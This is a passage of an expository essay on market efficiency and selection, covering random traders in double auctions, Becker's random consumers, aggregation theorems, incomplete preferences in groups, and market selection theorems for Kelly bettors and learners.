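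If the designers chose the frequency well, the market was about as efficient when only some trades cleared the other quotes as when every trade did. A rule based on a band of prices around the best quotes was equally efficient, and it brought traders' profits closer to what they would have made at the equilibrium price.

These results support Gode and Sunder's view that rules matter, but they also show that the cause is more specific than the double auction as a whole. Many real markets keep quotes standing. People can handle this by withdrawing a bad quote and replacing it, whereas a random trader depends on the market's rules to make it quote again.

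### Whether random traders would last

A market of random traders may be efficient yet vulnerable to a newcomer with a better strategy. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman (2018) looked for such strategies in a simulated securities market with 16 ordinary traders and one market maker, a trader that always offers both to buy and to sell. The security's value changed over time, and traders returned repeatedly to buy or sell.

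Wright and Wellman's random traders were more refined than Gode and Sunder's. Each demanded a random profit from a set range, such as 380 to 420. Most versions also accepted an existing offer if it gave them at least half the profit they demanded. Wright and Wellman chose ten such strategies and searched for Nash equilibria, in which no trader can gain by switching alone to another available strategy. They found 20 equilibria across different subsets of the ten strategies. Ten of these were trivial because only one strategy was available.

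They then replaced one random trader with a reinforcement learning program. Each time it arrived, the program chose among the same ten strategies, but it could base its choice on the state of the market, such as recent prices and the profit available from trading immediately. In all 20 cases, it learned to earn more than the random traders around it.

The gains from learning were small. In one equilibrium over the full set of ten strategies, the learner earned 468.1 and the random traders 461.8, a difference of 1.4 percent. A trader that switched to one of the worse random strategies would have lost more than that. When Wright and Wellman removed the random traders' ability to accept a good-enough price, the learner's average gain rose from 4.7 to 10.9, so this simple response to the market captured much of the benefit of learning. Wright and Wellman conclude that well-tuned random traders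 are a reasonable approximation for many studies. But the tuning matters, and Gode and Sunder's untuned traders quote anywhere within their limits.

A profitable deviation gives traders a reason to switch strategies, but Wright and Wellman did not simulate a whole population switching. Cliff (2021) let traders in a simulated market keep adjusting how they skewed their random quotes. Each strategy's profitability depended on the other traders' strategies, which were also changing. The mix of strategies stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of interactions at a time and then changed.

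A strategy that beats the others may make the whole market work worse if everyone adopts it. Cliff's lectures describe a tournament at the Santa Fe Institute with more than 30 trading programs and $10,000 in prizes. The winning program, by Todd Kaplan, made no quotes until the best bid and best ask were close together or the period was nearly over, and then took the deal. It relied on other traders' quotes, so it performed poorly against copies of itself.

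### What each outcome requires

The experiments point to different requirements for different outcomes.

| Outcome | Do random traders with a no-loss constraint achieve it? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| High efficiency | Usually | Private limits on quotes, priority for the best quotes, and repeated chances to quote |
| Prices that narrow within a period | Yes, if traded units leave the market | Early trading of the most profitable units |
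| Average price near equilibrium | Only when supply and demand are suitably balanced | Traders who adjust to the market, at least in asymmetric markets |
| Prices that stay near equilibrium from period to period | No | Some memory or learning |
| Equilibrium profit for each trader | No | Prices near equilibrium, and trades between the right people |
| Resistance to better strategies | No, but well-tuned versions come close | Unclear, since adaptive strategies can also displace one another |

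Efficiency is also the outcome most likely to survive a sudden change in supply and demand. A random trader learns nothing from past trading, so if its value changes from 10 to 6, its next bid falls within the new limit. The market should return to high efficiency at once, as long as the new supply and demand curves are not among the unfavourable ones and traders have time to keep quoting. But nothing steers prices to the new equilibrium. Cliff and Bruten's original experiments showed that ZIP traders do adapt to such shocks. In 2006, Cliff complained that most comparisons of trading programs kept supply and demand essentially fixed, even though researchers often justified studying these auctions by how well the auctions adapt to change.

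## Whether a population behaves like one maximizer

A market can be efficient at one set of values and costs without behaving like a single agent. A harder test is whether one utility function accounts for everything a population buys as prices and incomes change. Economists assume that it does when they model all the consumers in a country as one "representative" individual with its own preferences. But a population can fail this test even if its members are coherent maximizers, and can pass it even if they are not.

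### Consumers who choose at random

People usually buy less of a good when its price rises. The standard explanation is that each person maximizes utility within a budget. In *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962), the economist Gary Becker replaced this person with a consumer who picks at random among the combinations of goods that use up the budget.

Peck (2006) sets out a version with two goods, x and y. A consumer with income I spends a random share α of it on x, which has price p, and the rest on y, which has price q. The consumer therefore buys

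x = α × I / p

Suppose each consumer has an income of 100 and spends a random share of it on x, with every share between 0 and 1 equally likely. The average share is one half, so at price p consumers buy an average of 50/p units of x. When the price rises from 1 to 2, average purchases fall from 50 to 25.

Now take a consumer who maximizes the utility function √(xy). If this consumer spends a share α on x, utility is

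√(xy) = I / √(pq) × √(α(1 − α))

This is largest when α is one half, whatever the prices and income, so the maximizer also buys 50/p units of x. One utility function thus describes the random consumers' average purchases exactly, although none of them maximizes anything. If they all draw new shares after the price rise, a quarter of them buy more x than before, but these differences cancel out in a large population.

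Individual consumers who choose at random can easily contradict themselves. With an income of 100, and prices of 1 for x and 2 for y, a consumer might buy 20 x and 40 y. With the prices swapped, the same consumer might buy 40 x and 20 y. Each time, the other combination would have cost only 80, so no utility function fits both choices if more of each good is better. The population's average purchases do not conflict. They are 50 x and 25 y at the first prices and 25 x and 50 y at the second, and each combination would have cost 125 at the other prices, which is more than the income of 100.

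A random consumer has only a one in nine chance of contradicting itself across these two budgets, so most random consumers would pass a consistency test with so few choices. Moscati and Tubaro (2011), in *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, survey six experiments that compared real people with Becker's random consumers. They consider the claim that people behave "as if" they were maximizing to be a weak defence of rational choice theory.

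A price rise also makes consumers poorer, which could by itself explain the fall in purchases. *The economic consequences of homo economicus* (Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer, 2013) describes how Becker dealt with this by raising income until the old average purchase was affordable again. If y costs 1, income must rise to 150 after the price of x doubles. Random consumers then buy an average of 37.5 units of x, still fewer than the 50 they bought before the price rise.

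Becker also considered inert consumers, who repeat their last purchase whenever they can. With the higher income, those who used to buy 50 units of x or fewer can still buy the same amount. The others have to change their purchases, and the most they can now buy is 75 units. If they choose at random, average purchases across all consumers fall to about 31 units.

*Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (Shalizi, 2018) concludes that budgets produce the population's behavior and that how people make decisions hardly matters. Becker's treatment of producers relies more on a filter, since firms cannot keep running at a loss. Shalizi also points out a problem for economists who infer people's welfare from what they buy. The function √(xy) predicts the random population's purchases perfectly, but it doesn't describe what any of these consumers want.

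The match with a maximizer also depends on how the goods are categorized. Suppose shops start selling y in red and blue packets at the same price, and the random consumers treat these as two goods. If every split of the budget among the three goods is equally likely, the average share spent on x drops to a third. At a price of 1, average purchases of x fall from 50 to about 33. Someone who maximized √(xy) and did not care about packet color would still buy 50.

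### Where the prices come from

The economist Israel Kirzner objected to Becker's argument later in 1962. Becker's consumers respond to a new price, but the model doesn't explain how the price came about. In Langlois's (2009) version of the objection, from *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, somebody on the supply side has to set prices, presumably firms that notice changes and respond rationally. Kirzner thought that prices move towards equilibrium because people whose plans have failed make better ones. According to the editors of a later edition of his *The Economic Point of View* (1960), Kirzner also thought Becker had implicitly assumed that people pursue objectives.

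Kirzner also thought economists should not discard purposes as evidence. Liberty Matters' *Austrian versus Chicago Formalism* (2018) quotes his remark that no physicist would dare ignore purpose "if molecules acted purposefully".

Becker was not persuaded and published a short reply in 1963, which Kirzner answered. In that reply, according to Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer, Becker did not acknowledge the problem of how prices form. They suspect that he tacitly relied on the imaginary auctioneer of standard theory. Sunder also says that Becker assumed such an auctioneer, and describes the random-trader experiments as combining Becker's random choice with the rules of Smith's auction.

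Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer believe those experiments refute Kirzner's objection, because random traders generate prices without an auctioneer or purposeful price-setter. That seems too strong, because in lopsided markets the average price can be far from equilibrium unless traders adjust their margins, as Cliff and Bruten's did. Kirzner was wrong if he meant that trade requires purposeful people, but he had a point about what moves prices to equilibrium.

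### Maximizers whose choices do not add up

People who each make consistent choices can form a population whose combined choices are inconsistent. Suppose Ann owns 100 units of flour and Bob owns 100 eggs. They can buy and sell both goods in a large market, where an egg always costs 1 and the price of flour varies. Each wants to make as many meals as possible. Ann's recipe takes two units of flour and one egg, and Bob's takes one unit of flour and two eggs.

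| Price of flour | Ann's meals | Bob's meals | Total flour used | Total eggs used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25 | 40 | 90 | 105 |
| 2.00 | 40 | 25 | 105 | 90 |

Together, Ann and Bob use more flour when it is expensive, and they make the same kind of mistake as the inconsistent random consumer. When flour costs 0.50, their joint wealth is 150, and they could have bought the combination they choose at the higher price for 142.50. When flour costs 2, their joint wealth is 300, and they could have bought the combination they choose at the lower price for 285. No single utility function fits both choices, even though Ann and Bob each maximize perfectly. This happens because expensive flour makes Ann richer relative to Bob, and Ann's recipe needs more flour.

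Between 1972 and 1974 the economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed how far this can go. Their theorem concerns excess demand, which is the amount of each good that people want at given prices minus the amount they own. In any population of standard maximizers, total excess demand has three properties:

- It changes without jumps as prices change.
- It stays the same if all prices double.
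- Its total value is zero, because people can spend only what their possessions are worth.

The theorem is that, leaving aside prices close to zero, any pattern with these three properties is the total excess demand of some population of maximizers, with no more people than there are goods. Maximization by individuals therefore guarantees no other properties of total excess demand.

A market of perfect maximizers can therefore have many equilibria, or an equilibrium that prices move away from. If Ann and Bob were the whole market, supply would match demand only at a flour price of 1. At a price of 2 they would want 105 units of flour when only 100 exist, and the shortage would push the price higher. Sunder cites a 1960 proof by Herbert Scarf that even simple economies may fail to reach equilibrium when an auctioneer adjusts prices in this way.

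The theorem allows people to have any tastes and possessions, so it does not show that real populations behave this badly. It does mean that economists cannot justify a representative individual just by assuming that everyone is rational. Alan Kirman made this argument in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992) and added that a representative individual can mislead even when one exists. It may respond to a new policy differently from the population it represents, and may prefer one situation to another when everyone in that population prefers the opposite.

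Becker's random population avoids Ann and Bob's problem because all its members spend money in the same way on average. Moving income from one random consumer to another leaves expected total purchases unchanged. This holds even if the members are not coherent, as long as they are alike in how they spend extra income. Kirman suggested that variety among people might also make total demand well behaved. Peck relates Becker's model to work of this kind by Werner Hildenbrand, which allows any distribution of characteristics and any finite number of goods.

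Voting can produce incoherence without any prices or wealth. In an example that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century, three people rank three drinks:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tea | Coffee | Juice |
| 2 | Coffee | Juice | Tea |
| 3 | Juice | Tea | Coffee |

Three voters can each have a consistent ranking of tea, coffee and juice while the majority prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, each by two votes to one. If the three voters choose their rankings independently and at random, a cycle like this occurs about 5.6 percent of the time.

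### Groups that need everyone's consent

Majority votes can lead a group back to where it started because each vote may leave somebody worse off. *Why Subagents?* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, considers groups that act only when all their members agree. Every change such a group accepts improves things for each member. No series of accepted changes can therefore return the group to where it started with less money, so nobody can exploit it for a sure loss. The same is true of Ann and Bob, as long as neither accepts a trade that leaves them worse off.

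Such a group may still have no single utility function, because its preferences can be incomplete. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) illustrates this with an example in which Wentworth and Lorell have to share a pizza.

| Topping | Wentworth's utility | Lorell's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

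Wentworth vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy and Lorell vetoes the reverse, so the pair keeps whichever it already has.

Indifference cannot explain why the pair refuses to swap mushroom and anchovy in either direction. If the pair were indifferent, those two toppings would have equal utility, and so would anchovy and pepperoni, which the pair also refuses to swap in either direction. Mushroom and pepperoni would then have equal utility, but both people prefer pepperoni.

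Wentworth argued that what a market as a whole will accept depends on how earlier trades distributed wealth among the traders, so two markets facing the same prices may respond differently. He also argued that any unexploitable system with incomplete preferences can be viewed as a committee of maximizers, each with a veto. If so, selection against exploitable systems could produce such committees rather than single maximizers.

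### Contracts that complete a group's preferences

Wentworth changed his mind after the researcher Nate Soares persuaded him that such groups miss out on gains that a contract could secure. Soares published part of their discussion as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*.

Suppose the pair starts with mushroom on half of all days and anchovy on the rest. On mushroom days somebody offers them anchovy, and on anchovy days somebody offers them pepperoni. With vetoes in place they refuse both offers, which gives Lorell an average utility of 2 and Wentworth 1.5. If each gives up one veto, they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half. Lorell's average rises to 2.5 and Wentworth's to 2.

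The simple contract fails if the offers are unbalanced. If the pair starts with mushroom on a fifth of days and anchovy on the rest, Lorell's average utility falls from 2.6 to 2.2, because the pair trades away anchovy so often. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery. When they sign, Wentworth gives up his veto for certain, but Lorell gives up his only with probability one quarter. The expected share of anchovy days then stays at four-fifths, and pepperoni replaces mushroom for the other fifth. Lorell's expected utility rises to 2.8, and Wentworth's rises from 1.2 to 1.4.

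Each outcome of the lottery leaves the pair with preferences that a single utility function can describe. If the lottery removes both vetoes, the pair ranks sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. If Lorell keeps his veto, the pair ranks pepperoni and anchovy equally, and the rest of the order stays the same.

These rankings have the form that a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi requires. As Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, states it, suppose that individuals and society all maximize expected utility, and that society respects any preference its members share. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

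U = Σ θᵢ × uᵢ

The lottery in effect determines how much weight each person's utility gets. Equal weights produce the full pizza ranking, but counting Lorell's utility twice as heavily as Wentworth's makes pepperoni and anchovy rank equally.

A contract can do the same for Ann and Bob. Suppose they agree to pool their wealth and divide it equally, whatever the price of flour. Then they use 105 units of flour and 97.5 eggs when flour costs 0.50, and 97.5 units of flour and 105 eggs when it costs 2. The contradiction disappears because a change in price no longer moves wealth between them. If the two prices are equally likely, the contract also raises the number of meals each expects from 32.5 to 33.75.

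Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strong incompleteness, the kind that no utility function can represent, is unstable. Members gain by removing it, and they can keep gaining until the group acts like one maximizer. Wentworth and Lorell challenge economists who deny that real markets have a representative agent, arguing that an intermediary could then get rich by arranging the missing contracts and taking a share of the gains. The argument also bears on the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to build AI systems that do not resist being shut down.

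The argument has several weak points, some of which Wentworth and Lorell raise themselves. The members may disagree about which offers will come. If Ann is sure that flour will cost 2 and Bob is sure that it will cost 0.50, each expects the pooling contract to cut their meals from 40 to 30, and neither will sign. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might then replace the contract. Their pizza eaters also plan ahead when they write the contract but, oddly, ignore the future when they vote on each swap. That makes more sense if a designer, or a process such as evolution or AI training, sets the preferences in advance.

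Bargaining can also fail when people have private information. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller each know only what the good is worth to themselves, and it is uncertain whether trade would benefit both, no voluntary arrangement without an outside subsidy can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens. Contracts cost money to write and enforce, too. The intermediary in Wentworth and Lorell's challenge would face both problems, so the absence of such contracts does not prove that markets already have complete preferences.

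A different objection applies to single agents. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives a rule that lets an agent with incomplete preferences avoid both accepting sure losses and passing up sure gains. The agent considers whole plans and rules out any that is worse than another plan it could have followed. An agent with the pair's preferences might swap pepperoni for anchovy, but it would then refuse to swap anchovy for mushroom, because it could have kept the pepperoni. It can refuse without having a preference between anchovy and mushroom.

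One reply is that an agent that commits to a plan at the start may then act much as if its preferences were complete. Even so, Petersen's rule weakens the argument that an agent with incomplete preferences will waste opportunities. The gains in the pizza example come from two people with vetoes who could each give something up, and an agent may have incomplete preferences without containing any such people.

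The case for completion is therefore strongest for groups whose members share beliefs and can easily write binding contracts. Other groups of perfect maximizers may never act like a single maximizer. Becker's consumers choose at random and make no agreements, yet as a group they do act like one.

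## Theorems on which traders a market keeps

Becker's consumers receive a new income each time they choose, so a poor choice does not reduce what they can spend later. Traders who reinvest their wealth carry their losses into later rounds. Trading is therefore a form of selection, because each round moves wealth from some traders to others and gives the winners more influence on prices.

The market selection hypothesis is the claim that markets shift wealth to traders with more accurate beliefs until only they affect prices. It resembles Alchian and Friedman's argument about firms, and economists relied on it for decades without a proof. Theorems now support it, but only under fairly strict conditions.

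### Traders who never learn in a market that does

Suppose two bettors can buy tickets before each toss of a coin. A heads ticket pays 1 if the coin lands heads, and a tails ticket pays 1 if it lands tails. The first bettor always believes the chance of heads is 0.6, and the second always believes it is 0.3. Each starts with half the total wealth and bets to maximize the expected logarithm of its wealth.

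To do this best, a bettor who believes that the chance of heads is p should spend a share p of its wealth on heads tickets and the rest on tails tickets, whatever they cost. Gamblers call this Kelly betting. Buying both kinds of ticket wastes no money, because a heads ticket and a tails ticket together always pay 1, so holding a pair is the same as keeping the money.

If total wealth is 1, there is one heads ticket and one tails ticket to divide. The price of the heads ticket therefore equals the total amount that the bettors spend on it. With wᵢ for bettor i's share of the wealth and pᵢ for its belief,

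price of heads = Σ wᵢ × pᵢ = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45

The first bettor spends 0.30 and gets two thirds of the ticket. If the coin lands heads, that bettor then owns two thirds of the wealth, and the next price is 0.50.

| Tosses so far | First bettor's wealth | Second bettor's wealth | Next price of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.45 |
| Heads | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0.50 |
| Heads, heads | 80.0% | 20.0% | 0.54 |
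| Heads, heads, tails | 69.6% | 30.4% | 0.51 |

After heads, each bettor's new share of the wealth is

new wᵢ = wᵢ × pᵢ / Σ wⱼ × pⱼ

This is also Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. An observer who initially thinks the chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.3 should, after one head, give 0.6 a probability of two thirds, which is also the first bettor's share of the wealth. The price always equals this observer's probability of heads. It therefore reflects the evidence from past tosses, although neither bettor ever revises its estimate.

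Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, derived this result for any number of bettors. They also simulated 100 bettors whose fixed beliefs were random numbers between 0 and 1. Over 150 rounds, the price closely followed the event's frequency so far.

The price also predicts almost as well as the best bettor, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. To measure this, charge each forecaster log(1/p) whenever something happens to which it gave probability p. Let L be the market's total charge and Lᵢ bettor i's. A bettor who starts with wealth wᵢ ends with wᵢ × e^(L − Lᵢ), and since nobody can own more than the total wealth of 1,

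L ≤ Lᵢ + log(1/wᵢ)

With two equally rich bettors, the market's total charge can exceed the better one's by at most 0.69, however many tosses there are.

### How much depends on the betting rule

The two bettors follow a rule that solves an optimization problem, and for someone whose beliefs are correct, no other rule makes wealth grow faster in the long run. This market is therefore weaker evidence than Gode and Sunder's that a system can optimize even if its parts do not.

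But the derivation assumes only that each bettor spends fixed shares of its wealth on heads and tails, not that it optimizes. A program that has no beliefs but always spends 60 percent of its wealth on heads would do exactly as well as the first bettor. Bayes' rule then describes how wealth moves among bettors with different shares, and beliefs matter only if they determine those shares.

KL divergence measures how far a trader's shares or beliefs, p, are from the true probabilities, q. It is

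D(q‖p) = Σ qₛ × log(qₛ / pₛ)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes s. It is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise. If the true chance of heads is 0.6, the first bettor's KL divergence is zero and the second's is

0.6 × log(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.7) = 0.192

using natural logarithms. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, show that with constant shares, the growth rate of one trader's wealth relative to another's is the difference between their KL divergences. The second bettor therefore loses an average of 0.192 per toss in log wealth relative to the first. After 50 tosses with 30 heads, the first would be nearly 15,000 times as rich.

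Other rules do worse, even with good information. A trader who knows the chance of heads is 0.6 and wants to maximize expected money spends everything on heads when the price is below 0.6, and loses it all at the first tail. A trader who bets a new random share between 0 and 1 on heads before each toss loses 0.327 per toss relative to the first bettor, while always spending half on heads would lose only 0.020. The random trader would vanish even against the second bettor, because it sometimes bets almost nothing on the outcome that occurs.

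Many real gamblers bet only a fraction of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to betting the full Kelly amount with a belief between the gambler's own and the market price. When they simulated 100 bettors who each bet a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price kept fluctuating and behaved like an average of past outcomes in which each outcome counts 4 percent less than the one after it.

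Selection can also make prices worse. If the coin is fair, the first bettor's belief of 0.6 is closer to the truth than the second's 0.3, so the first bettor ends up with all the wealth and the price converges to 0.6, which is less accurate than the starting price of 0.45. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) distinguishes markets that balance different beliefs from markets that select among them. Balancing can produce a price that is more accurate than any trader's belief, but selection in this market eventually produces a price no more accurate than the best-informed trader's belief.

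### Beliefs and patience in complete markets

Traders in real markets also consume some of their wealth, and they may not want to maximize its logarithm. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, survey the theorems that allow for this. Their first result, from 1992, is that a trader eventually owns everything if their rule for saving and investing gives their share of wealth the highest expected growth rate, whether or not the rule comes from maximization. In 2000 Alvaro Sandroni let traders choose their savings as well as their investments, and showed that if some traders have correct beliefs and all are equally patient, only traders whose beliefs become correct survive.

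Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to a broad class of economies. They assumed:

- Markets are complete, which means that traders can bet on every possible outcome separately.
- There are finitely many traders. Each maximizes expected utility over an endless future and discounts later consumption.
- Extra consumption is worth less to people who already have a lot, and its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.
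- The total amount of goods stays between fixed bounds.
- Nobody gives zero probability to something that can happen.

The result is simplest when outcomes are independent draws from one distribution and traders know this, although they may be wrong about the probabilities. Each trader then has a survival index,

survival index = log β − D(q‖p)

where β is the trader's discount factor. A discount factor of 0.98 means that utility one round from now counts 98 percent as much as utility today. Any trader whose index is lower than somebody else's vanishes, which means that its consumption falls towards zero.

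Patience can therefore make up for bad beliefs. Suppose the true chance of heads is 0.6, but the first bettor is impatient and the second is patient.

| Bettor | Belief | Discount factor | log β | KL divergence | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.80 | −0.223 | 0 | −0.223 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.98 | −0.020 | 0.192 | −0.212 |

With log utility, the first bettor consumes 20 percent of its wealth each round and the second only 2 percent. The first wins more in bets than it loses, but not enough to make up for its higher consumption. Its share of total wealth falls toward zero, and the price converges to 0.3. The first bettor would need a discount factor above 0.809 to survive.

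### Why attitudes to risk drop out

The survival index does not include the utility function, so a cautious trader and a bold one with the same beliefs and patience have the same index, even though caution affects how much people bet.

In a complete market, traders can buy consumption for each possible history h of outcomes up to round t. They keep buying until a little more is worth exactly its price. If u′ᵢ(cᵢ) is the extra utility that trader i would get from a little more consumption, this gives

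βᵢᵗ × pᵢ(h) × u′ᵢ(cᵢ) = kᵢ × price(h)

where pᵢ(h) is the probability that the trader gives to the history and kᵢ is a constant. All traders face the same price, so it cancels when we divide the second trader's equation by the first's:

u′₂(c₂) / u′₁(c₁) = constant × (β₁ᵗ × p₁(h)) / (β₂ᵗ × p₂(h))

The right side depends only on patience and beliefs. If the two bettors are equally patient and the true chance of heads is 0.6, the logarithm of the right side grows by an average of 0.192 per toss, so the left side must grow too. The first bettor's extra utility cannot fall to zero, because the total amount of goods is bounded. The second bettor's extra utility must therefore rise without limit, which happens only if that bettor's consumption falls to zero.

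Risk aversion still affects how fast the second bettor's consumption falls. In a common family of utility functions, u′(c) = c^(−γ), where a higher γ means more risk aversion and γ = 1 gives log utility. Once the first bettor owns almost everything, the logarithm of the second's consumption falls by 0.192/γ per toss, so the decline takes four times as long with γ = 4 as with log utility.

A weaker form of the comparison between the market and Bayes' rule also holds. Massari (2017), in *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs*, proves that if traders are equally patient, the price of a claim on a long history stays within a constant factor of the discounted probability a Bayesian would give it. This is true for any mix of attitudes to risk, under assumptions like Blume and Easley's.

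Attitudes to risk matter again if the economy keeps growing. If the logarithm of total goods rises by g per round, a trader with risk aversion γ effectively loses γ × g from its index. Suppose growth is 2 percent per round, the first trader has correct beliefs and γ = 1.5, and the second believes in a 0.55 chance of heads and has γ = 1. Growth lowers the first trader's index by about 0.030. The second trader's index falls by only about 0.025, with 0.020 due to growth and 0.005 due to its wrong belief, so the second survives and the first vanishes. Blume and Easley point out that the cause is really a preference about timing, since the same thing would happen without uncertainty. People with a high γ want steady consumption, so they save less in a growing economy.

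In *Market Selection* (2017), Leonid Kogan and colleagues study more general economies and show that the hypothesis holds if the total amount of goods is bounded. In a broader class of economies, traders' survival depends on how the size of their forecast errors compares with their attitudes to risk.

### When nobody can bet against a mistake

The theorems also fail if markets are incomplete. Blume and Easley illustrate this with two traders who can save only by buying one asset, which doubles their money each round. One trader knows this, but the other expects it to triple their money. Both have γ = 0.5 and a discount factor of about 0.35.

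With these numbers, the informed trader's best plan is to save a quarter of its wealth each round, and the optimist's is to save three eighths. Both earn the same actual return, so the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the informed trader's grows by a factor of 1.5 each round. If they start with equal wealth, the informed trader has 40 percent of their joint wealth after one round and less than 2 percent after ten.

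The optimist's mistake makes it consume less than it would if it knew the truth, so it gets less enjoyment. But the mistake does not reduce its wealth, because the informed trader has no way to profit from it. If the traders could bet directly on the asset's return, the informed trader could take the optimist's money every round. Blume and Easley built a more elaborate version of the example in which adding such a bet completes the market, so the optimist vanishes.

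In the simple example, the outcome depends on the utility function. With log utility, both traders would save the same share of their wealth whatever return they expected, so neither would gain on the other. With γ above 1, the optimist would save less than the informed trader and would fall behind.

### Noise traders

Noise traders are people who trade on signals that contain no information. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann argued in two papers that such traders might last. In 1990 they showed that noise traders can earn higher expected returns than informed traders because they take more risk. They held the number of noise traders fixed, so they could not show whether noise traders survive. In 1991 they argued that overconfident traders can come to dominate a market, but they assumed that these traders' trades did not affect prices.

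Blume and Easley object that survival depends on expected log returns, which can be low even when expected returns are high. Suppose a coin has a 0.6 chance of heads and every correct bet pays double. One trader knows the odds and splits its money 60 to 40 between heads and tails. An overconfident trader believes the chance is 0.9 and splits its money 90 to 10.

| Trader | Expected change in wealth per toss | Typical long-run change per toss |
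|---|---|---|
| Correct belief | +4% | +2% |
| Overconfident | +16% | −25% |

De Long and colleagues anticipated a version of this objection. They argued that most noise traders may fail, but a few will be lucky enough to keep the group's share of wealth growing. In the coin example, if each overconfident trader bets on a separate coin, average wealth in an infinitely large group grows by 16 percent per toss. After 100 tosses, however, traders whose coins have landed heads at least 93 times hold more than half of the group's wealth. Fewer than one trader in ten trillion would be that lucky. Any finite group eventually has no traders lucky enough to sustain this growth, and its share of wealth falls to zero. Blume and Easley's objection seems decisive for markets like this one, but it does not rule out noise traders in incomplete markets.

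### Accurate prices without accurate survivors

Selection can favour lucky traders in an infinite population, even when traders set the prices themselves. *Market selection in large economies* (Massari, 2019) gives an example with an urn that starts with one red and one white ball. In each round someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. Skilled traders can see inside the urn, so they always know the correct probability of red. Unskilled traders each hold a fixed belief about that probability, and their beliefs cover every value between 0 and 1. All traders have the same discount factor and the same γ, which is below 1.

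The skilled traders' share of wealth shrinks toward zero. Whatever the long-run proportion of red balls, some unskilled traders happened to believe in it from the start, and they grow rich. As a group, the unskilled traders assign every history the same probability as the skilled traders do. But each unskilled trader expects unusually good returns on the histories it considers likely, and with γ below 1 this makes the group save more. The skilled traders' decline is slow. With γ = 0.5, their wealth relative to the unskilled group's shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√t, or tenfold between round 100 and round 10,000.

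Prices still become accurate, because the surviving traders' beliefs match what the urn produces. Prices can therefore be right even if accurate traders do not survive.

Even when inaccurate traders are ruined, prices may still be wrong. Massari cites a 2006 paper by Kogan and colleagues on economies in which people consume only at the end. In these economies, traders whose share of wealth falls to zero can still affect prices permanently if they are overconfident about extremely unlikely events. For example, suppose a trader with 0.1 percent of the wealth bets half of their money on an event whose true chance is one in a million. If everyone else bets according to the true probability, the price of a claim on the event is about 0.0005, or 500 times too high. The effect lasts only if the events the trader overbets on become rarer as the trader's wealth shrinks.

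### A trader who is never less accurate but goes broke

If two traders' beliefs are equally far from the truth, they have the same survival index. Suppose a coin is fair and two equally patient traders have log utility, but one believes the chance of heads is 1/3 and the other believes it is 2/3. Each owns nearly everything at some times and almost nothing at others, and the price never settles.

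Massari adds a third trader, who copies the beliefs of whichever of the other two is richer. When those two are equally rich, the copier believes the probability is 1/2, which is correct. The copier goes broke, even though in every round the copier's belief is at least as close to the truth as the others' beliefs, and sometimes closer.

The reason is that the copier always switches late. Suppose the two traders are level and the next toss is heads. The trader who believed in 2/3 takes the lead, having bet 2/3 of its wealth on heads when the copier bet only 1/2. The copier then makes the same bets as the leader until the other trader catches up. By that time the copier has fallen behind both of them by a factor of

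(1/2) / (2/3) = 3/4

Each time the lead appears and then disappears, the copier loses another quarter of its wealth relative to the others. With a fair coin, this repeats forever.

This matters for one of Blume and Easley's theorems, which compares traders by adding up the expected inaccuracy of their beliefs in each round. That test implies that the copier should dominate the market. *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Massari, 2013) had already disproved the theorem with a counterexample. The reliable test for equally patient traders compares the probabilities they gave to the entire history. The survival index for fixed beliefs and independent draws does not depend on the disproved theorem.

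### Markets in which traders learn

Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos compare traders that learn in different ways. They measure each trader's regret, the extra log wealth it would have gained with the best constant shares, chosen with hindsight. The difference between two traders' regrets gives the change in their relative log wealth. A trader therefore survives only if its regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than some fixed amount.

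A trader can fail this standard even if it learns the coin's true probability of heads. Suppose a trader starts with no opinion about the coin and always estimates the chance of heads as (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2). After 6,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, its estimate is almost perfect, but its earlier mistakes have left it with only about 1/80 of the wealth of a trader who started equally rich and knew the true probability. Its regret keeps growing with the logarithm of time, so its share of the wealth shrinks toward zero. A Bayesian with a short list of possible probabilities learns faster, and if the right one is on the list, it survives even against a trader who knows the truth.

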